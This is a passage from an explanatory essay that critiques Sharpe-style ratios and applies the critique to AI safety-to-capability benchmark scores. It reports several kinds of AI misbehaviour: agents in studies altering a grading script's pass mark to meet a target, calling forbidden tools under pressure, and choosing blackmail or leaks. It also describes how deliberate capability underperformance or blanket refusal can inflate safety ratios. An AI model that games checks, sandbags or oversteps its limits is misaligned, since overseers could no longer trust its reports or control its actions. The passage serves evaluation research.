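But the corrected ratio depends on how much of a fund the investor holds. An investor with half their money in Fund B and half in the riskless asset would have lost 1% with a standard deviation of 10%. Their ordinary ratio would still be −0.1, but their corrected ratio would be −0.001, which is better than Fund A's.

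This mixture also suggests that Fund B did better, since it lost only half as much as Fund A at the same level of risk. Akeda, in *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio*, also defends the ordinary ratio, arguing that the usual preference for less risk at the same return is wrong in periods of negative returns. Smetters and Zhang (2013), in *A Sharper Ratio*, consider investors who can also bet against a fund they expect to lose. These investors should rank funds by the square of the ratio, and Fund A is more useful to them because it loses more reliably. For other investors, if all the available funds have negative expected excess returns, the riskless asset is the best choice and the order of the funds hardly matters.

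Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, has this problem. Models estimate the probabilities of events that people bet on in a prediction market, and the benchmark simulates a $1 bet on whichever side each forecast favours. Keeping the dollar counts as the riskless alternative. The benchmark ranked 23 models and a baseline that follows the market's prices, and all 24 had negative Sharpe ratios. OpenAI's o3 came first with −0.013.

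| Model | Average payout per $1 | Rank by payout | Sharpe ratio | Rank by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.982 | 1 | −0.076 | 14 |
| o3 | $0.959 | 5 | −0.013 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | $0.943 | 6 | −0.044 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.876 | 17 | −0.023 | 3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than twice as much per dollar as GPT-5 but ranks eight places higher by Sharpe ratio. A model that loses money can get a better ratio just by having more volatile payouts. That may not explain the whole difference, because the payouts are averaged over individual bets, while the ratios are calculated over events, which can include many bets. The payouts are also uncertain, with margins of 4 to 11 cents for these four models. The Sharpe ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model forecasts best, but clearly none of them made money on average with this betting rule.

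C/R has the same problem if C is corrected for guessing. MiMo's MMLU accuracy after steering, 21.3%, becomes −0.049 when corrected. Its C/R would then be −0.49 with an R of 0.10 and −0.12 with an R of 0.40, so the model would score better if it were four times as unsafe.

### Gains that lower the ratio

Suppose Fund C is equally likely to earn an excess return of 1% or 3%. Its mean is 2%, its standard deviation is 1% and its Sharpe ratio is 2.0. Fund D is equally likely to earn 1% or 11%, so its mean is 6%, its standard deviation is 5% and its Sharpe ratio is 1.2. Fund D's lower return equals Fund C's and its higher return is greater, but its ratio is much lower because the standard deviation counts a return far above the mean as risk.

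Hodges (2001), in *"No-Good-Deal" Bounds*, has a more realistic example, which Smetters and Zhang give in full. One asset has seven possible excess returns, from −25% to +35% in steps of 10 points, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.500. A second asset is identical except that its best return, which has a 1% probability, is 45% instead of 35%. This raises the mean from 5.00% to 5.10% and the standard deviation from 10.00% to 10.34%, so the ratio falls to 0.493. The second asset is still better, because its chance of exceeding any given return is at least as high as the first's and sometimes higher, which economists call first-order dominance.

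A single very good month can also lower a fund's Sharpe ratio. If the stock fund in Simons's example had a thirteenth month with an excess return of 30%, its monthly ratio would fall from 0.49 to about 0.46. Auer and Marohn (2024), in *Computational dynamics of information ratios*, found the same defect in the information ratio, which compares a fund with a market benchmark instead of a riskless asset.

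Hodges proposed a generalised ratio that ranks the two assets correctly. It assumes an investor who can hold any amount y of an asset and chooses y to make the average of e^(−yr) as small as possible, where r is the excess return. Gains always lower this average, while large losses raise it steeply. If M is the smallest average the investor can reach, then

generalised ratio = √(−2 ln M).

For returns that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is e^(−yμ + y²σ²/2). It is smallest when y = μ/σ², which gives M = e^(−μ²/2σ²) and a generalised ratio of μ/σ, the ordinary Sharpe ratio. The generalised ratio is 0.498 for the worse of Hodges's two assets and 0.500 for the better. It can't be used to rank Funds C and D because neither fund ever loses, so an investor would want unlimited amounts of either, and the ratio is infinite for both.

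The Omega ratio divides the average gain above a chosen threshold by the average shortfall below it. Klar and Müller explain in *On Consistency of the Omega Ratio with Stochastic Dominance Rules* that the ratio respects first-order dominance. With a threshold of zero, the ratio is 7.1/2.1 = 3.38 for Hodges's worse asset and 7.2/2.1 = 3.43 for the better one.

### The Sharpe score for language models

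The Sharpe score that Sakai and colleagues proposed in 2024 can also fall when a model improves. The models they tested are long out of date, but the score is a useful example of what can change when evaluators adapt a finance ratio. Its formula is

Sharpe score = μ / (ασ + 1),

where μ is a model's average score over differently worded prompts, σ is the standard deviation between wordings, and α is the weight given to that spread, normally 1. A model that scores 0.70 on all 14 wordings of a test gets 0.700. If it improves to 0.80 on one wording and stays at 0.70 on the others, it gets 0.689.

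In place of the riskless return, the score should subtract the chance rate, which is what a model would get without understanding the task. Sakai and colleagues leave it out because it is constant for each task. However, the score divides each model's average by a different number, so subtracting a constant c has a different effect on each model:

(μ − c)/(σ + 1) = μ/(σ + 1) − c/(σ + 1).

The last term is larger for models with a smaller spread, so including the chance rate lowers their scores more. This reverses the order of two models on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is acceptable English and has a chance rate of 0.691. The spreads below are calculated from the published averages and scores.

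| Model | Average accuracy | Spread | Sharpe score | With chance rate subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-inst | 0.847 | 0.013 | 0.836 | 0.154 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.858 | 0.030 | 0.833 | 0.162 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the score depend on the unit. Llama-2-13B averages 0.871 on CoLA and has the best Sharpe score, 0.851. With percentages instead of decimals, Llama-2-13B scores 87.1/3.35 = 26.0 and falls behind Llama-2-13B-inst, which scores 84.7/2.32 = 36.6. An ordinary Sharpe ratio is the same in either unit.

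When the scores are decimals, the spread is so small compared with 1 that the result is close to μ − μσ, the average minus a small penalty, and behaves more like a subtraction than a ratio. Sakai and colleagues had good reason to measure the spread, since some models did much worse when the prompt asked for a letter instead of a number. But reporting the average and the spread separately would have avoided these problems.

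### Manipulation

A fund manager can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio by giving away its largest gains. If Fund D's manager gave away any gains beyond 3%, the fund would become Fund C and its ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.0. In practice, managers sell such gains through call options, which give the buyer any rise above an agreed price in return for a fee.

A manager can also raise the ratio by accepting rare losses. Suppose investors pay 2% a year for insurance against a crash that has a 5% chance of happening and costs the seller 20%. The seller earns 1% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4%, which gives a ratio of 0.23. Hodges notes that for unrelated bets, the square of the best combined ratio is the sum of the squares of the separate ratios. A manager whose fund has a ratio of 0.40 could therefore reach √(0.40² + 0.23²) = 0.46 by selling the insurance, without any skill at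 choosing investments.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues identified the option strategies with the highest expected Sharpe ratio in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002). These strategies cut off the largest gains and accept larger losses in the worst cases. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), they found that manipulation can greatly affect popular performance measures even when trading is expensive.

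The same paper derives a measure that managers can't manipulate. Let x be one plus the fund's return, divided by one plus the riskless return, so that 1.03 means the fund beat the riskless asset by 3%. The derivation looks for a function u(x) whose average over all periods is the fund's score. Using a plain average means that the best decision in one period doesn't depend on earlier results, so a manager can't raise the expected score by, for example, taking fewer risks after a lucky start. The function must always increase, so that giving away gains never helps, and it must become flatter as x grows, so that added risk without added return lowers the average. If the ranking also shouldn't depend on the size of the fund, u has to be a power function:

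u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where ρ sets how strongly the measure counts against risk. To turn the average into a return, let Θ be the steady rate that would give the same average. A steady fund has x = e^Θ in every period, so e^((1−ρ)Θ) must equal the average of x^(1−ρ), which gives

Θ = ln(average of x^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ).

Goetzmann and colleagues choose ρ so that a manager with no special information does best by holding the market benchmark. With ρ = 3, Θ is 1.97% for Fund C and 5.49% for Fund D, which ranks them correctly. A fund that beats the riskless asset by 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other month has an average excess return of 0.39% a month, but its Θ is −1.6%.

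The choice of ρ can't be avoided. Smetters and Zhang proved that, in general, no measure can correctly rank return distributions of every shape without using investors' preferences. They suggest that each fund publish a ratio for each of several standard levels of risk aversion.

Θ also can't reflect a loss that hasn't happened yet. The fund with the 1% monthly gain has a 70% chance of getting through three years without a crash. If it does, its measured Θ will be about +1%. Its Θ would be negative if averaged over all possible three-year records, but an investor sees only one. This may be why performance pay is harder to protect from gaming than performance measures are. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without skill can profit from any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even if it postpones bonuses or takes them back after losses.

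An AI developer can similarly trade away usefulness by making a model refuse more requests. Suppose a model has C = 0.60 and R = 0.10, so its S/C is 1.5 and its C/R is 6. The table shows two ways to change the model.

| Version | C | R | S/C | C/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Refuses anything that looks sensitive | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 24 |
| Refuses nine requests in ten at random | 0.06 | 0.01 | 16.5 | 6 |

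Like moving money into the riskless asset, refusing at random leaves C/R unchanged. S/C rises elevenfold, although the model has become almost useless. Refusing whatever looks sensitive raises both ratios, and C/R quadruples even though the model refuses a fifth of the science questions it used to get right. If the capability test has no sensitive-looking questions, C won't fall and the evaluator won't notice the loss.

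Leaving out part of the record can also produce an impressive ratio. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) tested five models as managers of simulated share portfolios over 26 fortnightly rounds. Each model was tested both as a committee of agents with fixed roles and as a single agent. As a committee, Qwen3-235B had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82 and beat all eight passive strategies, such as holding an index. But it completed only 5 of the 26 rounds, and the ratio covers only those five.

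This was a malfunction, not deliberate manipulation. The model kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of room for text, and in seven attempts it never completed more than 10 rounds. Working alone, it finished all 26 rounds five times, with an average Sharpe ratio of 1.20, the lowest of the ten combinations of model and mode. Among the reliable combinations, Claude Haiku 4.5 in committee mode had the highest ratio, 3.21. Qu and Chen also score reliability, discipline and three other qualities, and Qwen3-235B's committee had the lowest combined score. An AI evaluator who drops crashed runs before calculating S/C or C/R could likewise rank an unreliable model first by accident.

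The length of the measurement period also affects a fund's Sharpe ratio. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* warns that lengthening the period can be a way to manipulate the ratio, and notes that Sharpe recommended short periods, such as months. For example, a fund whose monthly excess returns alternate between +3% and −1% has a monthly mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%. Over any two consecutive months, it earns about 2%, so the standard deviation of its two-month returns is zero.

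Averaging test items before measuring their spread can hide variation in the same way. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly with one wording of the prompt, and the other half correctly with another wording. Its average is 0.50 with both wordings, so the spread in the Sharpe score is zero, even though every answer switched between right and wrong.

### Short records and the best of many trials

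Even without any manipulation, a Sharpe ratio based on a short record is very uncertain. In 2002 the economist Andrew Lo showed that, for independent returns following a bell curve, its standard error is about

√((1 + SR²/2) / T),

where SR is the ratio per period and T is the number of periods. For Simons's stock fund, with a monthly ratio of 0.49 over 12 months, this is 0.31. The annual ratio of 1.69 therefore has a 95% margin of about ±2.1, and the fund might have no true excess return. A fund with an annual ratio of 0.5 would need more than 15 years of returns to show that its ratio is above zero.

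Lo also warned against multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 when one month's return helps to predict the next. In his data, this overstated one hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%.

Claude Haiku 4.5's Sharpe ratio of 3.21 in CLQT is based on one year of fortnightly returns, which gives it a standard error of about 1.1 by Lo's formula. Qu and Chen report a much smaller variation of ±0.42 between repeated runs of another model. Those runs all use the same year of share prices, so they measure the effect of the model's own randomness but not how it would do in another year. Shares also did well that year. The main US index had a Sharpe ratio of 2.29 and fell 8.9% at worst. The reliable portfolios' committee-mode ratios of 2.3 to 3.2 are therefore weak evidence of skill.

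Choosing the best result of many adds an upward bias. In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the best ratio with the one that luck alone would produce. If N strategies have no true excess return, the best measured ratio is expected to be about

SE × (0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(eN))),

where SE is the standard error of one ratio, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, and e is 2.718. For 10 strategies this is 1.6 standard errors, and for 100 it is 2.5. With one year of returns, the best of 100 worthless strategies would typically show an annual ratio of about 2.5.

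The deflated ratio is the probability that the best strategy's true ratio is above zero, after allowing for the luck involved in picking the best of several and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. For a strategy with an annual ratio of 2.0 after 12 months, this probability is 96% if it was the only one tried and 65% if it was the best of 10.

Luck can decide a ranking by C/R even more easily. Suppose 20 equally capable models each have a true unsafe rate of 1% and answer 200 test items. The expected number of unsafe answers per model is two, but each model has a 13% chance of giving none. The chance that at least one of the 20 gives none, and therefore has an infinite C/R, is 94%.

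### Rare severe harm in the SHARP study

The standard deviation is a poor summary of rare disasters. The fund that usually gains 1% and sometimes loses 60% has a monthly standard deviation of 6.1%. Another fund could have the same mean and standard deviation, and therefore the same Sharpe ratio, but almost never lose more than 30% in a month.

R contains even less information about severity. Suppose model X causes 1 unit of harm in each of 10 uses out of 100, and model Y causes 10 units in a single use out of 100. Their average harm is the same, but R is 0.10 for X and 0.01 for Y, so if the models are equally capable, Y's C/R is ten times as high. The average harm over the worst 5% of uses reflects the difference in severity, since it is 1 unit for X and 2 for Y.

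Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, report such a worst-5% average for 11 models, in a study published in January 2026. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language models judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The four judgements, each between 0 and 1, combine into one harm score:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

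An answer with 0.2 on all four gets an H of 0.59. Because the worst answers bunch together near 1, the study uses the log-risk, −ln(1 − H), which has no upper limit. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average log-risk | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 |
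| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

The published results for the 11 models don't support the claim in the study's summary that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same average, and their worst-case figures differ by only 8%. On these prompts, ranking the models by worst case instead of average changes only the order of those two.

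A ratio of capability to risk changes when it uses worst-case risk instead of average risk. Llama 3.1 405B has 13.6 times the average log-risk of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 5.0 times the worst-case log-risk. If the two models were equally capable, Claude's advantage in the ratio would be almost three times as large with average log-risk as with worst-case log-risk. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as meaningful only for ordering models, so neither multiple should be read as an amount of harm.

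Abhishek and colleagues recommend setting a maximum for the worst-case figure and excluding models above it. A limit of 4 would admit five of the 11 models. Only 80% of pairs differ clearly in their worst cases, so some models are too close to rank reliably. They also warn that a model may have a low log-risk because it refuses or evades questions, so a worst-case measure doesn't solve the problem of blanket refusal.

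### Which failures affect S/C

S/C has no measure of spread, so it avoids the problem that lowered Fund D's ratio. If a model becomes safer on a few prompts and stays the same on the rest, its S/C always rises. S/C can still rank a dominated model above a better one, because capability is in the denominator and a gain in capability lowers the ratio. Negative numerators aren't a problem as long as S lies between 0 and 1.

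Manipulation is a bigger problem for S/C than for the Sharpe ratio. Moving money into the riskless asset leaves a Sharpe ratio unchanged, but refusing requests at random can raise S/C almost without limit. A developer could also raise S/C by deliberately making the model do badly on the capability test.

Ratios of safety to capability scores also hide disasters more than risk-adjusted ratios in finance do. A 60% loss in one month at least raises a fund's measured standard deviation, but one unsafe answer in 1,000 lowers the safety score S by only 0.001, however severe the harm.

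S/C, like any ratio of measured scores, is subject to sampling error. Fieller's interval accounts for the uncertainty in a single ratio but not for the bias from picking the highest of many. If 18 identical models each had a true S/C of 1.33, measured with a standard error of 0.09, the highest measured S/C would be about 1.50 on average. An evaluator who published only that result would overstate the model's ratio by about 12%.

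## Comparing safety and capability without dividing them

An evaluator can answer most of the questions behind a safety-to-capability ratio while keeping the two scores separate. A correlation shows whether safer models also tend to be more capable, and the residuals show which models are safer than their capability predicts. Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. A Pareto frontier excludes any model that another model beats on one score and at least matches on the other. To choose among the remaining models, someone has to set a limit on risk or state a weight for each score.

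### Correlations and residuals

The evaluator collects both scores for as many models as possible, plots them, and fits a line that predicts safety from capability. A model's residual is its safety score minus the predicted score, so a positive residual means the model is safer than typical for its capability. The line fitted earlier to the 18 models, S ≈ 0.449 + 0.23C, predicts a safety score about 0.02 higher for every 10-point increase in GPQA accuracy.

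| Model | Safety score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.52 | +0.37 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.81 | 0.53 | +0.28 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.63 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.55 | −0.31 |

Residuals place o3-mini well above Mistral-Nemo, whereas S/C ranks Mistral-Nemo higher. Residuals also don't depend on where the capability scale's zero is. Correcting GPQA for guessing moved Mistral-Nemo from sixth to second by S/C, but it leaves every residual unchanged because the fitted line shifts with the scores. Residuals still require a capability scale with equal intervals and a roughly linear relationship between safety and capability.

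In this table, though, residuals add little to the safety scores. GPQA accuracy accounts for only about 2% of the variance in safety, so the fitted line predicts a safety score between 0.51 and 0.63 for every model. Ranking by residuals mainly moves o3-mini from fourth place to sixth, because the line predicts slightly higher safety scores for more capable models. Llama-3.1-8B still comes first, since neither residuals nor ratios distinguish inability from good conduct.

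Models are typically about 0.21 from the fitted line, so o3-mini's residual of +0.14 is not unusual. A residual also compares a model only with the others in the table. Residuals from a fitted line always average zero, so some models would have positive residuals even if every model in the table were dangerous.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues used correlations to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They scaled the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests so that each test had the same average and spread, then combined them into a principal-component score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. They called a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

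Scores on two benchmarks that developers used as evidence of "alignment" with human preferences were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades 80 conversations, and 0.62 for the votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Both benchmarks' correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same as their correlations with capability, so a developer could probably have raised both scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

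The models in that study are long out of date, and the two benchmarks measure which answers people prefer, so the result doesn't apply to tests of harmful conduct. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as noted in the study, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero.

*PropensityBench* tests how models behave, and it is designed so that a weak model can't look safe merely by being incompetent. An agent gets a task, a safe tool that always returns an error, and a forbidden tool that works. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages telling it to finish. Even a weak model can call the forbidden tool, because the tool needs no inputs. Twelve models used it in between 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) and 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of scenarios.

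The correlation between safety and LMArena rating was about 0.10, and the study concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, which allows for a substantial relationship in either direction. The study's text and chart caption are also inconsistent about whether the 0.10 refers to safety or to its opposite. Results depended heavily on the wording of the test. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

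The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues shows how much a correlation can depend on which models an evaluator includes. The correlation between two safety tests was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a tradeoff, but +0.02 with 18. The question is still not settled, because leaving out a single developer can change the later figure to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

They also correlated capability, measured as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores, with three other kinds of result. Capability predicted success on simulated retail tasks fairly well, with a correlation of +0.60. Another test gives models 100 fictional decisions in which they can choose to blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding those acts was −0.44, which appears to be evidence that more capable models behave worse.

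Wang and colleagues then added 19 models, and the correlation for all 40 was −0.16. For the new models alone, it was +0.07. Subsets of the larger group with the original mix of developers had a typical correlation of −0.17, so a different mix of developers doesn't explain the change. Newer models may be different, or the first 21 may have been unrepresentative. It isn't possible to tell from these data, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, and the intervals for both correlations include zero.

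For resistance to jailbreaks, the same expansion raised the correlation from +0.08 to +0.34, and this time the interval was just above zero (+0.03 to +0.60). So more capable models were somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks but no better, or slightly worse, at avoiding blackmail. Even within this one study, the relationship between capability and safety depends on the safety test, so an evaluator who makes a claim about it should name the test.

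### Comparing models from the same family

A correlation across developers mixes the effect of capability with everything else that differs between companies. The evaluator can remove some of those other differences by calculating the relationship between safety and capability within each developer or product family. It is best to look at each group separately before averaging them.

Among the 18 models, the relationship between safety and GPQA score differs by developer. OpenAI's six models rank in the same order on both measures, and safety rises by about 0.12 for every 10 GPQA points, five times the slope for the whole table. Meta's three rank in opposite orders, and safety falls by about 0.20 for every 10 points. Fitting one common slope within developers gives +0.04 per 10 points (95% interval −0.07 to +0.15), which doesn't match either company's slope.

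The averages that Wang and colleagues found within six developers hide the same disagreement. These are the separate rank correlations between capability and safety:

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
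| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

Qwen's more capable models resisted jailbreaks better but blackmailed or leaked more often. Each figure is unreliable on its own, however. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12.

The differences between developers are easier to see. Among three models with similar capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After the adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on this test and more than half on jailbreaks. Something other than MMLU and GPQA scores clearly matters a great deal. Safety training is an obvious candidate, but the audit can't show that it is the cause. Concordia AI's monitoring in 2025 also found that DeepSeek's and Qwen's risk rose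 and then fell in several areas, while Grok's risk of loss of control rose sharply.

The same method works for other kinds of group. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared general knowledge in each language (MMLU) with the success rate of attacks. Across the 100 model-language pairs, attacks tended to succeed less often where knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average from the scores weakened the correlation to −0.03. The original pattern came from some models being better overall and some languages being safer overall, so it is not evidence that teaching a model more Spanish would make it safer in Spanish.

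#### Successive models in HearsayBench

*HEARSAYBENCH*, from October 2026, allows a direct comparison between the two approaches. In its 400 scenarios, people ask for help without spelling out what limits their options. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and a model that misses this may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. The capability score measures whether the person could act on the advice, so it is much narrower than a GPQA score or an Elo rating. The harm score measures whether following the advice could get the person hurt or punished. Both run from 1 to 5, and a higher harm score means safer advice.

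Across the study's 15 models, the published averages for capability and safety correlate at +0.92, and each extra point of capability goes with 0.47 more points of safety, although the study's heading for this result is "Safety Does Not Follow Capability". Four models with low scores on both account for part of that correlation, which is +0.65 among the other 11. Some of the correlation probably comes from the scoring itself, because one automated judge gave both scores to the same answers, and because advice that a person can't follow is often dangerous to try.

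Inside each family, the gain in safety is smaller than the line across all models would suggest.

| From | To | Capability | Safety | Safety per point of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 | +0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
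| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Claude-Opus-4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 | −0.13 |

So the heading overstates the result for the whole set of models, but it fairly summarizes what happened when Anthropic's and Google's customers moved to a stronger model. Even OpenAI's scores improved unevenly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1-Sol, by 0.75 for physical harm but only 0.23 for social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer.

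#### Larger and smaller siblings

Comparing two sizes of one model comes even closer to isolating capability. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under pressure to hit a target that they can reach only by breaking a rule. The current version covers 12 models, including some from 2026. It has 40 scenarios, each in two wordings, and four language models rate how badly the agent behaved. A run counts as misaligned if the median rating is at least 3 out of 5.

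The study includes two pairs of siblings.

| Smaller → larger model | Misaligned runs | Same result | Safe → unsafe | Unsafe → safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B → 120B | 28.8% → 36.2% | 66 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B → Max-Preview | 43.8% → 28.8% | 66 | 1 | 13 |

Of the 14 runs that changed with model size in each family, the larger gpt-oss model did worse in 10 and the larger Qwen model did better in 13. If size made no difference, each of these runs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would then come up 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 1 about 0.2% of the time. Both percentages are a little too low, because the two wordings of a scenario share most of their content. The improvement in Qwen is therefore convincing, but the decline in gpt-oss could be luck.

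The transcripts suggest how extra ability can make an agent either more or less safe. In one scenario, an agent grades students and needs an 85% pass rate. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script and reported the true rate, 71%. The larger one read the script, found that it could change the pass mark, and lowered it until everyone passed. In another scenario, an agent chooses tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and is supposed to keep the cost under $500. The smaller Qwen model ordered $450 of laboratory tests and left out a CT scan. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered the scan, although this took the cost over the target.

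Even sibling models may differ in more than size. Li, Fung and colleagues presume that each pair had the same training, but outsiders can't check this for Max-Preview, which is proprietary. Comparisons between generations are weaker evidence about capability, because a developer changes many things at once. The newer model had a lower rate of misaligned runs in five of nine families and a higher rate in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between 5.1 and 5.5. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs this comparison, whatever caused the change.

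### The frontier

A buyer comparing finished models can begin by removing the dominated ones, meaning those that another model matches or beats on both safety and capability and beats on at least one. The remaining models form the frontier. This method needs no weights and uses only the order of the models on each scale, so measuring capability by accuracy, Elo rating or time horizon gives the same frontier if all three rank the models the same way.

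Four of the 18 models are on the frontier: Llama-3.1-8B, Claude-3-Haiku, Llama-3.1-70B and o3-mini. Someone choosing a model on these two scores alone can ignore the other 14. The safety lost relative to the capability gained differs greatly across the three steps from the safest model on the frontier to the most capable.

| Move | Safety given up | GPQA points gained | Safety given up per 10 points |
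|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to Claude-3-Haiku | 0.08 | 2.9 | 0.276 |
| Claude-3-Haiku to Llama-3.1-70B | 0.03 | 13.4 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-70B to o3-mini | 0.01 | 30.5 | 0.003 |

The first rate is about 84 times the last, so no single number can describe the tradeoff between safety and capability in this table. Because three different companies built the four models, the rates also describe the tradeoff a buyer faces when choosing among them.

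Small errors can change a frontier, because it depends on which of two close scores is higher. Each of the 44 AgentHarm tasks is worth 0.023. If o3-mini had behaved safely on one more task, it would have dominated Llama-3.1-70B, and with two more it would also have dominated Claude-3-Haiku. An evaluator should therefore keep models that are within the error margin of the frontier.

Being on the frontier doesn't show that a model is good either. The safest model is always on the frontier, however useless it is, so a model that refused every request would always be there.

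Mixing models can shrink the frontier further. If an operator randomly sends half of all requests to Llama-3.1-8B and half to o3-mini, the average safety score is 0.83 and the average accuracy is 53.8%, both better than the scores of Claude-3-Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B. But the averages don't reflect that a user whose harmful request fails can send it again and may reach the other model.

#### Concordia AI's risk frontier

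Concordia AI, whose Risk Index came up earlier, also publishes a frontier, but this one marks the most worrying models at each level of capability. A model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score, so developers should want to keep their models off it. In Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025, most of the models on this frontier were reasoning models.

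Concordia AI's explanation for this is that reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability and about the same on safety. That is enough to put them on the risk frontier, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models less safe. The same scores would tend to put them on the ordinary frontier too, since a model dominates another if it is more capable and equally safe.

o3-mini, which is a reasoning model, illustrates this. Counting ties as dominated, eight of the 18 models are on the risk frontier, and o3-mini is one of them, although it is also on the ordinary frontier and is among the safest in the table. The most capable model is always on a risk frontier, because no other model can have a higher capability score. It would be there even with a perfect safety score.

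Concordia AI's frontier is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. If capability rises and safety stays the same, the potential for harm may well grow, because the remaining failures come from a more competent system. A regulator with time to study only a few models could reasonably start with the ones the frontier identifies, but shouldn't treat that list as a ranking of how badly models behave.

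### Risk limits and weighted sums

A frontier leaves several candidates, and choosing one requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The simplest way to express that judgement is to set a limit on the risk score, exclude every model above it, and take the most capable of the rest. For the 18 models, the choice depends heavily on the limit.

| Highest R allowed | Models that pass | Most capable of them | GPQA |
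|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | o3-mini | 77.2% |
| 0.22 | 3 | Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7% |
| 0.20 | 2 | Claude-3-Haiku | 33.3% |
| 0.15 | 1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% |
| 0.10 | 0 | None | – |

Tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.22 gives up 30.5 points of accuracy to exclude a model that missed the new limit by less than one task, so a limit needs a rule about measurement error. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that R is below 0.25. With 44 tasks and the cautious standard error used earlier, only Llama-3.1-8B passes. To pass, o3-mini would need the same measured R of 0.23 on about 1,200 independent tasks.

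A model's failure rate remains uncertain even if it never fails in testing. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs in the 40 scenarios used by Li, Fung and colleagues, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate per scenario is 8.8%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 72 scenarios without a failure.

A weighted sum lets the two scores offset each other:

V = wS + (1 − w)C,

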